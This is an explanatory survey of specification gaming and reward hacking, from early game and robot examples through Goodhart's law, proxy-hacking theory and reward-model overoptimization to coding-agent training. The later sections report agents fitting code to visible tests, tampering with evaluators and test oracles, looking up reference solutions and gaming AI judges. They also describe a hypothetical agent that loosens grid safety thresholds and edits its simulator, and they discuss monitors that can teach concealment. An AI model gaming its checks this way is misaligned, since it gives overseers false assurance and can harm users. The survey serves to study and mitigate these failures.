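# Specification gaming and the loss of human intent as oversight weakens

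## What people want, what they write down and what gets checked

Specification gaming occurs when an AI system does what its instructions or score literally call for but not what people wanted. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind define it in *Specification gaming* (2020) as behavior that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". This happens because developers cannot train or judge a system directly on what people want. They use something they can measure, such as a test result, a game score or a reviewer's approval, and a system can do well on that measure while doing the work badly. Similarly, a student who gets marks for correct homework can copy a classmate's answers and learn nothing.

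Much of the recent evidence comes from software. A coding agent is a language model that plans a change to a code base, edits the files, runs tests and repairs what fails, with little human input. It often submits the result as a pull request, a proposed change that someone approves or sends back. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes a typical arrangement in which the agent that writes the code also writes the tests, chooses the expected outputs and reports that the change is ready.

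### Intent, specification and verifier

Intent means what the people who asked for the work want, including whatever they never wrote down. A specification is the written or coded statement of the task: instructions, a list of requirements, a set of tests or a formula for awarding points. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, shows how much the two can differ even when the request is as short as removing the duplicates from a list of integers. Two programmers could satisfy this instruction and return different results for the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One would keep a single copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, while the other would drop every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. A human programmer can ask which result the customer needs, or may know from the surrounding work. A language model tends to follow the reading that its training data make more likely.

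More precise wording narrows this gap but does not close it. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote in Dafny, a language in which a computer can check a program against its requirements. The program was supposed to find the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers rated it as strong, yet a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because no clause requires the result to include all the shared elements. Lahiri concludes that only the user can say whether a specification is right, since the intent exists only in the user's head.

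A verifier judges the work. It can be a test suite, a scoring model, a proof checker or a person. A software test has an input and an oracle, which determines the right output. To test a program that squares numbers, a programmer might supply 3 as the input and 9 as the oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden's 1978 work. For many systems, no document specifies the right output, so the last resort is a person, who may know of expectations and norms that nobody wrote down. An oracle can accept a wrong output or reject a right one. When a coding agent writes its own tests, the oracle and the code can contain the same mistake.

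Tests don't fully match the specification either. A test suite tries only a few of what is usually a vast number of possible inputs, so passing it shows that a program meets the specification only for those inputs. Tests can also require something the specification doesn't. In a pilot on 20 small programming tasks, Sion and April found one program that failed an extended test suite only because the suite required a particular result for a negative input, a case the task description had left open.

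The result of a check becomes a proxy once someone uses it in place of the intent. Test pass rates and user ratings are common proxies, and they are useful as long as they rise and fall with how well a system does what people want.

### Requirement, specification, world and program

The software engineers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out a precise account of these relations long before coding agents existed. They began by studying formal methods for describing what software should do. In *Foundations of Requirements Engineering*, Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood more basic issues, such as what it means to refine a requirement. "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", published in 1997, presents the mature form of their framework. It separates the machine (a computer with its program) from the environment (the part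 of the world where people will notice whether the machine works).

Four letters carry the account. R is the requirement, a condition that the customer wants to hold in the world. S is the specification, a condition on what the machine does at the boundary where it meets the world. W stands for the assumptions about the world, which should hold whatever the machine does. P is the program. In the notation that Sion and April apply to coding agents, good work needs two things:

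P ⊨ S  and  S ∧ W ⊨ R

Here ⊨ can be read as "guarantees" and ∧ as "and". The program has to satisfy the specification, and the specification and the assumptions together have to guarantee the requirement. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes E (for environment) instead of W. He also requires R to follow from the specification and E alone, so any fact the argument needs has to appear in one of them.

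Jackson's own example is a lift. Passengers want the car to stop at their floor, but the program can only switch a motor and read a sensor at each floor. W describes how the motor and sensors relate to the car's position. The sensor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. A program that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor comes on halts the car a quarter of an inch short of the floor, which is close enough. If wear lets the car coast for 12 inches, the program still satisfies S, but passengers face a step of almost four inches. Jackson distinguishes failures like this from ordinary programming errors because the hardware and software can both perform as specified and the result can still be a disaster.

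### A payment that must never charge twice

Online payments raise the same difficulty. A shopper presses "pay", the service charges the card, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The app cannot detect whether the charge went through, so it sends the request again. Here R is that a retry never charges the customer twice. Engineers call an operation idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

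The payments company Stripe handles retries with a key, a unique string that the app must generate and attach to a request and to every repeat of it. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, a service that receives a key it already holds does not repeat an operation that succeeded. In version 1 of Stripe's interface, it returns the saved response to the original request. Stripe can remove version 1 keys once they are at least 24 hours old, and it treats a request that reuses a removed key as new.

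An engineer might write this scheme as a rule, S, that two requests with the same key within 24 hours produce one charge. The matching assumption, W, is that the app reuses its key on every retry. Suppose the test suite has only one test of retries. It sends a payment, waits for the confirmation, sends the payment again with the same key and counts the charges. The oracle is that there is exactly one charge.

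Three quite different programs pass that test:

- **The order-checking program** stores the key, the shop's order number and the charge in one indivisible step, and it refuses a second charge for any order that already has one. It meets the intent. A retry that arrives three days late, or with a new key, costs the customer nothing.
- **The key-checking program** stores the key and the charge in one indivisible step and deletes the key after 24 hours. It meets the written rule and no more. A phone that spends two days offline and then retries will charge its owner twice.
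- **The late-recording program** charges the card, sends the confirmation and only then stores the key. During the test the confirmation always gets through, so the key is in place when the second request comes. If the connection drops, the program halts before it stores the key, and the retry produces a second charge. It meets only the tests.

Sion and April use the same requirement to illustrate what a report on a defective service should contain. In their counterexample, a payment request times out and is retried, resulting in two transactions. The same sequence makes the late-recording program fail. The key-checking program satisfies the specification but not the intent, so whether it is correct depends on which standard is applied.

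Sion and April name four gaps where the chain from intent to running software can break. Each has a counterpart in the payment service.

| Gap | Where it lies | Failure in the payment service |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Between R and S | The written rule has a 24-hour limit, and the customer's wish has none |
| Conformance | Between S and P | The late-recording program charges twice for one key within minutes |
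| Evaluation | Between the visible tests and S | The only retry test waits for a confirmation, so a lost one never occurs in testing |
| Model | Between W and the world in use | The app crashes, restarts and makes a new key for the same purchase |

Checking the program against the specification closes only the conformance gap, however thorough the check. A mathematical proof covers every possible input, while a test suite covers a few, but by Lahiri's account of verification, a proof also compares the program with the specification, so the key-checking program would pass. Addressing the evaluation gap requires withheld tests, which the agent cannot read while it works, in addition to visible ones. Sion and April rely on human approval for the requirement gap and on evidence from the software in use for the model gap.

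The requirement gap is easy to underestimate because a written rule looks complete to the person who wrote it. Sion and April wrote the specification for a service that handles documents and payments, then had to revise it after a pilot. For example, they had to state precisely that a key belongs to the user and not to one login session.

### Early cases of gaming

The best-known early cases date from 2016 and 2017 and come from small systems in games and simulators. Their developers used reinforcement learning, in which a system, or agent, tries out actions and shifts toward those that earn more points. The developer supplies a reward function that awards the points, and this function serves as the specification. Reward hacking is specification gaming in which the specification is a reward or score used in training or evaluation.

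OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle repeatedly, timing its turns to knock over three targets as they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

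In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov and colleagues wanted a simulated arm to stack one Lego brick on another. The arm was very unlikely to succeed by chance, so they added smaller rewards for intermediate steps, including grasping. They counted a brick as grasped if it was at least 3 centimeters above the table, reasoning that it could be there only if the arm was holding it. In one version they measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, which Krakovna and colleagues identify as its bottom face, and the agent collected the reward by flipping the brick over. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the reward depended on an assumption about the world, that a raised brick is a held brick, and the agent's behavior made that assumption false. With another version of the reward, the agent held the brick without stacking it, because letting go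 would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

A reward based on human judgment instead of a written formula can also be gamed. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained agents without a hand-written reward. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better one, and the software built a reward function that fitted those choices. The method suits goals that are easy to recognize and hard to write down. With about 900 judgments, a simulated figure learned to do a backflip. But OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) also reports that a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The judges wanted a real grasp, but from one camera angle they could not reliably tell it from an apparent one. The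 researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the judges estimate depth.

By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming. They attribute them to misspecified tasks, not to flaws in the learning algorithms. A researcher who only wants to know whether an algorithm can maximize a score may count gaming as a success. Unexpected solutions can also be good. Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol, surprised experts and helped win the game. Krakovna and colleagues place it on the same spectrum as the flipped brick and concede that they have no objective way to tell good surprises from bad ones. The difference depends on what people wanted, which can't be determined from the score.

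### Gaming and honest error

Specification gaming is defined by behavior and results, so a system can do it without intending to cheat or having any notion of cheating. The boat agent had no concept of a race. Circling earned more points, so training made circling more likely. The definition also covers a student who copies homework and knows that it is cheating.

Honest errors have a different origin from specification gaming. A program may contain a bug and fail its specification. Or its author may misread an ambiguous request, as with the duplicates in the list, and write code that faithfully carries out the wrong reading. Read literally, the definition could cover that misreading too, since the code follows the instruction but doesn't do what the person wanted. The difference is whether the check influenced the code. Sion and April describe tests that act as a reward, so an agent working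 toward a pass has no incentive to distinguish a correct program from one that merely passes. An agent that misread the request would have written the same code with no test.

The finished work may not show which of these happened. An agent could produce the late-recording payment program because it never considered a dropped connection, or because it kept changing the code until the test passed. The code and the double charge would be the same in both cases. Telling them apart takes evidence about the process, such as what the agent does when someone changes the test but not the request.

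## Why optimizing a measure moves results away from the goal

A proxy can be a good guide to the intent until someone starts optimizing it. The score in CoastRunners, for example, may have been a good guide until an agent searched for whatever raised it. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described it in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. The usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

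Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this happens:

- Regressional: the measure equals the goal plus some error, so picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest errors.
- Extremal: optimization reaches unusual cases, where the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: someone changes the measure without changing what it indicates, as when a teacher raises grades and nobody learns more.
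- Adversarial: another party with different goals exploits the measure, as in the (possibly untrue) story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

Every inexact measure has the regressional problem, but it is mild on its own. Suppose a score is the true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that the share of any gain in the score that comes from true quality is then Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)), where Var is the variance. Because the widths are equal, this share is one half. Choosing higher scores still yields better work, but the improvement is smaller than the gain in score.

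Whether harder optimization does damage depends on how often very large errors occur in the measure. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, where over-optimizing is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They prove that long-tailed errors, meaning huge errors are rare but not vanishingly so, favor the harmful outcome. A test suite that gives full marks to a few disastrous programs would have errors of this sort, and an agent that tries enough programs may find one of them.

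### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to optimize a proxy at all. Their definition compares policies. A policy π is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, and J(π) is the total reward it earns on average. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

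J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′)  and  J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no switch between two policies does this, the rewards are unhackable.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at one point. A proxy that awards a point only for the attic is hackable. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on this proxy and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, but their true rewards are 1 and 2. A proxy that awards a point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen. A plan with a higher score on this proxy always cleans at least one more of those two rooms, which makes up for the point lost if the kitchen stays dirty.

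This holds while the robot has to choose among eight fixed plans, one for each combination of rooms, but fails if the robot can randomize its choice. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen, never cleans the bedroom, and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. On average it earns 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 in true reward. If it switches to always cleaning only the attic, the proxy rises to 1 and the true reward falls to 1.

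Skalse and colleagues prove that over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), two rewards are unhackable only if one is constant or both rank every policy in the same order. Average reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. An agent that can act at random can adjust these frequencies slightly in any feasible direction, so unless the rewards meet one of those conditions, some adjustment raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that score near the top on the proxy does not prevent this, because small adjustments are still possible. Over a finite set of policies, by contrast, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, if at least two of the policies behave differently.

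The theorem rules out a guarantee against hacking, but it doesn't show that hacking will occur. The definition counts every conflicting pair of policies, including pairs that training would never reach. As Skalse and colleagues point out, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. But the proxy still counts as hackable, because that behavior is possible and would be hugely valuable while scoring low on the proxy.

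In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimized many proxies in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of experiments. They explain the fall by treating the possible policies as points in a many-sided solid whose faces represent limits on what the agent can do. The optimizer moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, and at first the true reward usually rises too. When the optimizer reaches a face, it can go no further in that direction and moves along the face instead, which still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

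### Two qualities and one score

Limited effort has a similar effect. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved that people with several tasks shift effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this result to AI. In the paper's model, work has several qualities, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The agent has a fixed amount of effort to divide among the qualities, and each has diminishing returns. The agent behaves as if it were maximizing a weighted average, with weight L on the evaluation and weight 1 − L on what people want. The model needs no assumption about what goes on inside the agent.

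Suppose a coding agent builds a payment service. Its users care equally about features and security, but the tests cover only features. The agent has one unit of effort, spends e of it on features and the rest on security, and each quality equals the square root of the effort it receives. The measured score is √e and the total value is √e + √(1 − e). The agent therefore maximizes

L√e + (1 − L)(√e + √(1 − e)) = √e + (1 − L)√(1 − e)

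At the best split, moving a little effort from one quality to the other gains nothing. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1/√e = (1 − L)/√(1 − e), and therefore

e = 1 / (1 + (1 − L)²)

| Weight on the evaluation (L) | Effort on features | Measured score | Security | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 1.09 |

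As L rises from 0 to 0.9, a manager who watches only the test score sees a gain of about 41 percent, while the service loses about 23 percent of its value. The loss comes from diminishing returns, because the last units of effort on features add little, and the same effort would have improved security a great deal. This happens even if the tests contain no mistakes.

### More tools, more ways to go wrong

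Wang and Huang's second result concerns agents with many tools. Each tool adds at least one thing that can go wrong, and so does each pair of tools that interact. A coding agent might use a database client correctly and a test runner correctly, but run the tests against a database that it has just altered. With T tools, and a fraction a of pairs that interact, the number of qualities to check is at least

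T + a × T(T − 1)/2

The number of things to check grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If the evaluation grows more slowly than that, the share it covers shrinks toward zero. Suppose every pair of tools interacts and a team can run five checks per tool. With 10 tools, there are 55 things to check (10 tools and 45 pairs), and the team can cover 50. With 100 tools, there are 5,050, and the team can cover 500, about 10 percent.

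Both assumptions behind this growth are questionable. Many tools in a large collection may never be used in the same task, so the fraction of pairs that interact may not stay the same as the toolbox grows. A single end-to-end test can exercise many pairs of tools at once, so checking may not take a fixed minimum effort for each quality.

Wang and Huang anticipate a related objection, that one scoring model could judge all of an agent's work. They reply that such a model gives feedback on only one dimension because it returns a single number. But the true value in their own model is also a single number, and an agent that maximized it would do exactly what people want. Whether a score is adequate depends on which qualities affect it and by how much.

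### How inevitable is the distortion?

Wang and Huang's proof supports a narrower claim than their description of reward hacking as "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". The proof requires L to be above zero, a condition they add to the axioms they present as undeniable. At L = 0, the agent divides its effort perfectly even though the tests leave out security. L is plausibly above zero for any agent that developers train on scores, but this has to be measured. Wang and Huang suggest estimating L by comparing an agent's behavior with and without evaluation. L could vary with the chance that a person reviews the work.

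The proof also gives no minimum size for the loss. At L = 0.1, the payment service loses about 0.14 percent of its value, which nobody would notice. Qualities can also overlap. For example, careful reasoning may improve both features and security, so effort on what the tests cover partly benefits what they miss. Wang and Huang acknowledge that this overlap weakens the distortion without removing it. The size of the gap in practice has to be measured, as the benchmark SpecBench does for coding agents.

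The loss is also relative to the best use of the same effort, so it doesn't mean that results get worse over time. A stronger agent can be more distorted and still produce more value. If the budget doubles, every quality in the example grows by a factor of √2, and the agent with L = 0.9 produces a total value of 1.55, more than the perfectly motivated agent produced with the original budget.

Wang and Huang also claim that the severity of hacking grows "without bound" as agents gain tools. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed budget, because an agent with one unit of effort can misdirect at most one unit, and no agent can lose more than all of the achievable value. In the two-quality example, the value never drops below 1, so the loss never exceeds 29 percent. The claim also relies on distortion increasing as coverage falls. Their first result does not prove this, and their own model can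 contradict it. With L = 0.5 and equally valuable qualities, checking one of two qualities loses about 5 percent of the value, while checking one of 100 loses about 0.5 percent. The loss is smaller with 100 qualities because the agent still divides most of its effort evenly among the unchecked ones.

That small loss depends on the evaluation giving the checked quality its true weight. If the evaluation multiplied that weight by 100, the loss in the 100-quality case would be about 80 percent. The share of qualities covered is therefore a poor guide to the loss unless the weights are also known.

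### Over-optimization in reward models

The multi-task model compares agents that give the evaluation different weights. Gao and colleagues instead studied what happens as a proxy is optimized more strongly. A reward model is a language model that predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and developers use its score to train other models. Human judgments are expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimized answers against a proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

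They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score changes the language model itself. To measure how far optimization had gone, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of the model's answers before and after. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score followed

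R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. The α term represents the early gain and the β term the growing damage. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. For reinforcement learning, it peaks where log d = α/β − 1. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

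The curves only partly match the variants of Goodhart's law. In the simple case where errors follow a bell curve, regressional error slows the gain in gold score but can't reverse it, so a fall must have another cause. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the extremal variant. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to favor length and keeps rewarding it when answers are already too long. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the fall. A larger language model gained less from optimization but did not over-optimize more.

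These results are from 2022, with models of the GPT-3 generation. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might not hold for systems that can manipulate the proxy, which theirs could not. Their setup also left out any difference between the gold score and what people want, which is the difference the robot hand exploited when it only appeared to grasp an object.

Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found over-optimization in these methods too, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted their data well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

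Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Let K be the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons in the training data, σ the spread of the true reward and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They prove, for rewards that follow a bell curve, that no method can achieve an average gain above

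σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The logarithm appears because M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the highest of many random draws from a bell curve rises very slowly as the number of draws grows. The bound implies that the divergence K should grow roughly in step with log(pM). Doubling the data therefore justifies only about 0.7 more units of divergence, and optimizing further risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

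Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M fit the best gold score with an R² of 0.992 (1 would be a perfect fit). Plain log M fit almost as well, at 0.990, while growth in direct proportion to M reached only 0.571. The evidence for slow growth is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the square root. All of it comes from a synthetic judge, and the researchers leave tests with human preferences to future work.

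### When a proxy stays safe to optimize

These results suggest two ways to use an imperfect proxy: stopping optimization early, or staying close to behavior that people already trust. Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for when to stop. It requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, treated as directions in the space of policies. Training stops when the gain in proxy reward per unit of change in behavior falls below a threshold proportional to sin θ. At that point, further optimization would lower at least one possible true reward within angle θ of the proxy.

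The stopping rule prevented the fall in true reward in every experiment, but it also gave up an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. This happens because the rule guards against the worst case even when the true reward would have kept rising. The guarantee also depends on θ, so if the proxy is further from the true reward than the developers believed, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

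In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) require a proxy to correlate with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under a trusted base policy. They consider the definition by Skalse and colleagues too restrictive because almost no realistic proxy satisfies it. Among ordinary human drivers, for instance, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed is a reasonable proxy for traffic flow. In their definition, reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy did.

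A penalty for moving away from the base policy can provably prevent optimization of a proxy from lowering the true reward. The proxy reward minus this penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the strength of the penalty as σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the spread of the proxy reward and r is its correlation with the true reward. The strength is zero for a perfect proxy but falls slowly as the proxy improves, from 0.87σ at a correlation of 0.5 to 0.44σ at 0.9.

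How developers measure distance from the base policy also matters. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they cautioned that the result could depend on their training settings. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend the chi-squared divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions, and apply it to the situations an agent reaches as well as its actions. In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and language-model training, their method prevented reward hacking more effectively than the usual penalty on actions.

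In software, passing tests may correlate with good code among programs that people wrote to meet a request. It is easy to overlook that this correlation gives little assurance about programs an agent found by searching for anything that passes.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) describe a hypothetical case without such limits. A highly capable coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid, and its reward depends on having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the code still passes. The grid is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The developers could forbid either change once they had thought of it, but they could not list every such change in advance.

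Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed proxy based on outcomes would need an impractically large amount of information about people's preferences to be safe for a sufficiently capable agent to optimize. The main theorem assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other, so knowing that one blackout is bad doesn't help predict whether another is. They relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes and argue that the proxy would still need a large amount of information, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work.

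They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the proxy carries, some proxy and some limited level of optimization do better than the best policy chosen with no information, as long as the policies tied for best without that information can differ in their actual results. The proof shows that a safe and useful level of optimization exists, but developers would still need some independent evidence of the true reward to find it.

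## How training teaches models to satisfy the check

Developers improve coding agents largely through reinforcement learning on programming tasks, where passing the tests earns the reward. The test result is therefore the proxy that training optimizes.

### One round of training

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, prepares tasks. Each task starts with a pull request that resolved a reported problem in a public project. Software separates the fix from the tests that came with it and restores the code to its earlier state. The agent receives this old code and a description of the problem. The tests can serve as the verifier if they fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code.

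The agent then attempts the task many times. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the agent may read different files or try a different repair each time. When an attempt ends, the training software runs the tests on the final code and awards a score, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

Finally, an update makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the rewarded attempts. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each reward with the average for the same task. A pass therefore has a large effect when most attempts fail, and a task that every attempt passes provides no training signal. The basic version gives every step of a passing attempt the same credit, because the test result does not show which steps mattered.

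In one of its attempts, the agent may happen on a shortcut that passes the tests without solving the problem, such as finding a copy of the published fix or writing code that works only for the tested cases. The tests check only the final code, so the shortcut earns the same reward as an honest solution.

In one early training run described in *Maco-RL* (2026), attempts that exploited an exposed reference solution made up 12.33 percent of all attempts on one set of coding tasks, but 42.84 percent of the rewarded ones. These figures imply that an attempt that used the shortcut was about 5.3 times as likely to earn a reward as one that didn't. The developers then removed the leaks they had found and protected the test files against tampering.

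A shortcut's advantage in passing the check compounds over rounds of training. Suppose 90 percent of a model's attempts are honest, and half of these pass, all with correct solutions. The other 10 percent use a shortcut that passes 90 percent of the time but never solves the task. After each round, the developer retrains the model to imitate its passing attempts, so the shortcut's share of attempts in the next round equals its share of passes in the current one.

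| Rounds of training | Attempts using the shortcut | Attempts that pass | Attempts that solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 54% | 45% |
| 4 | 54% | 72% | 23% |
| 10 | 98% | 89% | 1% |

The pass rate rises in every round while the share of real solutions falls. The shortcut spreads because it passes more often than honest attempts do, so it spreads fastest on tasks that are hard for the model. Actual training changes the model in smaller steps and also improves its honest attempts, so real solutions may increase for a while. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives the conditions under which training against a fixed, imperfect verifier raises the score and lowers correctness. It also proposes auditing some answers and using the results to correct the training updates. This method reduced gaming and increased correctness in simulations of simple one-step decisions.

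### What training adds

Training can't reinforce a shortcut that never occurs in any attempt, so what a model already knows matters. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open-weight models on hard programming problems, using a leaky evaluator to supply the reward. They also ran a strict evaluator that blocked three known ways of fooling the leaky one, but only for auditing. Some models learned about the leaky evaluator's weaknesses from their prompt, and others from synthetic documents in earlier training.

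All four models learned to game the evaluator, however they found out about its weaknesses. When the prompt described the weaknesses, the rewarded pass rate rose while the strict pass rate stayed near zero. Prompts that prohibited gaming delayed and reduced it but did not prevent it. The models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the problems were chosen to be difficult, so gaming was often the only realistic way to earn a reward. The pressure to game may be weaker for a model that can solve its tasks.

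*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of published models, each from before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the later model gamed its specification more often, with a relative increase of 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in coding settings and 43 percent elsewhere. Greater skill may explain part of the increase, because some of the earlier models made too little progress on the more complicated tasks to game them.

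Teaching a model good values beforehand may not prevent reward hacking. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers trained a model first toward a described character and then on coding tasks with exploitable tests, and the model still reward hacked.

### The Qwen Team's experiments

Some training tasks are themselves flawed. The Qwen Team found instructions only a few words long, instructions that relied on private discussions, and tests that required a typing error in the output. Training on such tasks can penalize correct work, so the team built a quality judge, a language model that explores the code, reads the tests and decides whether the instruction is clear and the tests match it. The judge agreed well with human reviewers about clarity, with an F1 score of up to 95 percent (100 is perfect agreement). Its highest score for judging whether the tests matched the instruction was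 81 percent.

Training on judge-approved tasks improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same. The judge also changed how the team interpreted failure. Unsound tasks were much more common among those that no attempt solved, so an unsolved task may be unsound rather than difficult.

Even a sound task can leave a shortcut open. The team had already deleted later changes from the projects' histories and cut off the network where a task didn't need it. An automated review of the agent's attempts then counted seven suspicious behaviors:

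| Behavior | Share of attempts | Pass rate when present |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tailoring the change to the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the evaluation software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with the tests' oracles | 3.7% | 47.3% |

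Only the two kinds of lookup had pass rates above the overall rate of 60.0 percent. The Qwen Team infers that its precautions reduced the advantage of the other five behaviors. But agents may tamper mostly when they are stuck, in which case a low pass rate does not show that tampering failed to help. The associations are also weak. Even retrieving the solution had a correlation of only 0.054 with passing.

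The team then added a monitor to the training. It records the agent's commands, network use and edits, compares them with a list of suspicious patterns and reduces the reward when it finds a match. The developers extend the list as new shortcuts appear. They compared models trained with and without the monitor on three benchmarks, with these average results:

| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
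|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the monitor | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Passed and flagged ("hacked") | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed and not flagged ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| All passes (hacked plus clean) | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate fell by almost 8 points, so a developer who looked only at test results would have preferred the model that cheated more. During unmonitored training, the pass rate stayed high while the clean rate dropped sharply in the late stages.

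*The Verification Horizon* credits the drop from 28.57 to 0.56 percent to the judge and the monitor together, but the comparison isolates only the monitor's effect. The count of clean passes also treats a flagged attempt as wrong even if its code works, so part of the 20-point gain may come from problems the agent could have solved but looked up instead.

The same monitor imposed the penalties and counted the gaming, so the 0.56 percent includes only gaming that it could recognize. Penalizing the visible signs of cheating can teach a model to hide it, as the evaluation organization METR warns in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). The Qwen Team partly guards against this by having a separate AI reviewer check passing attempts for shortcuts missing from the list.

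Models learn to game AI judges as well as tests. When the Qwen Team trained models to build web pages, it first used AI judges that evaluated only the source code and screenshots. The models learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores. A judge that clicked through the working page did not reward the extra length, and code length stayed stable.

### Do models misunderstand the request?

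Unlike the boat-racing agent, a language model can usually describe what people want from it. It might still game a test, either because it misread the request or despite representing it correctly.

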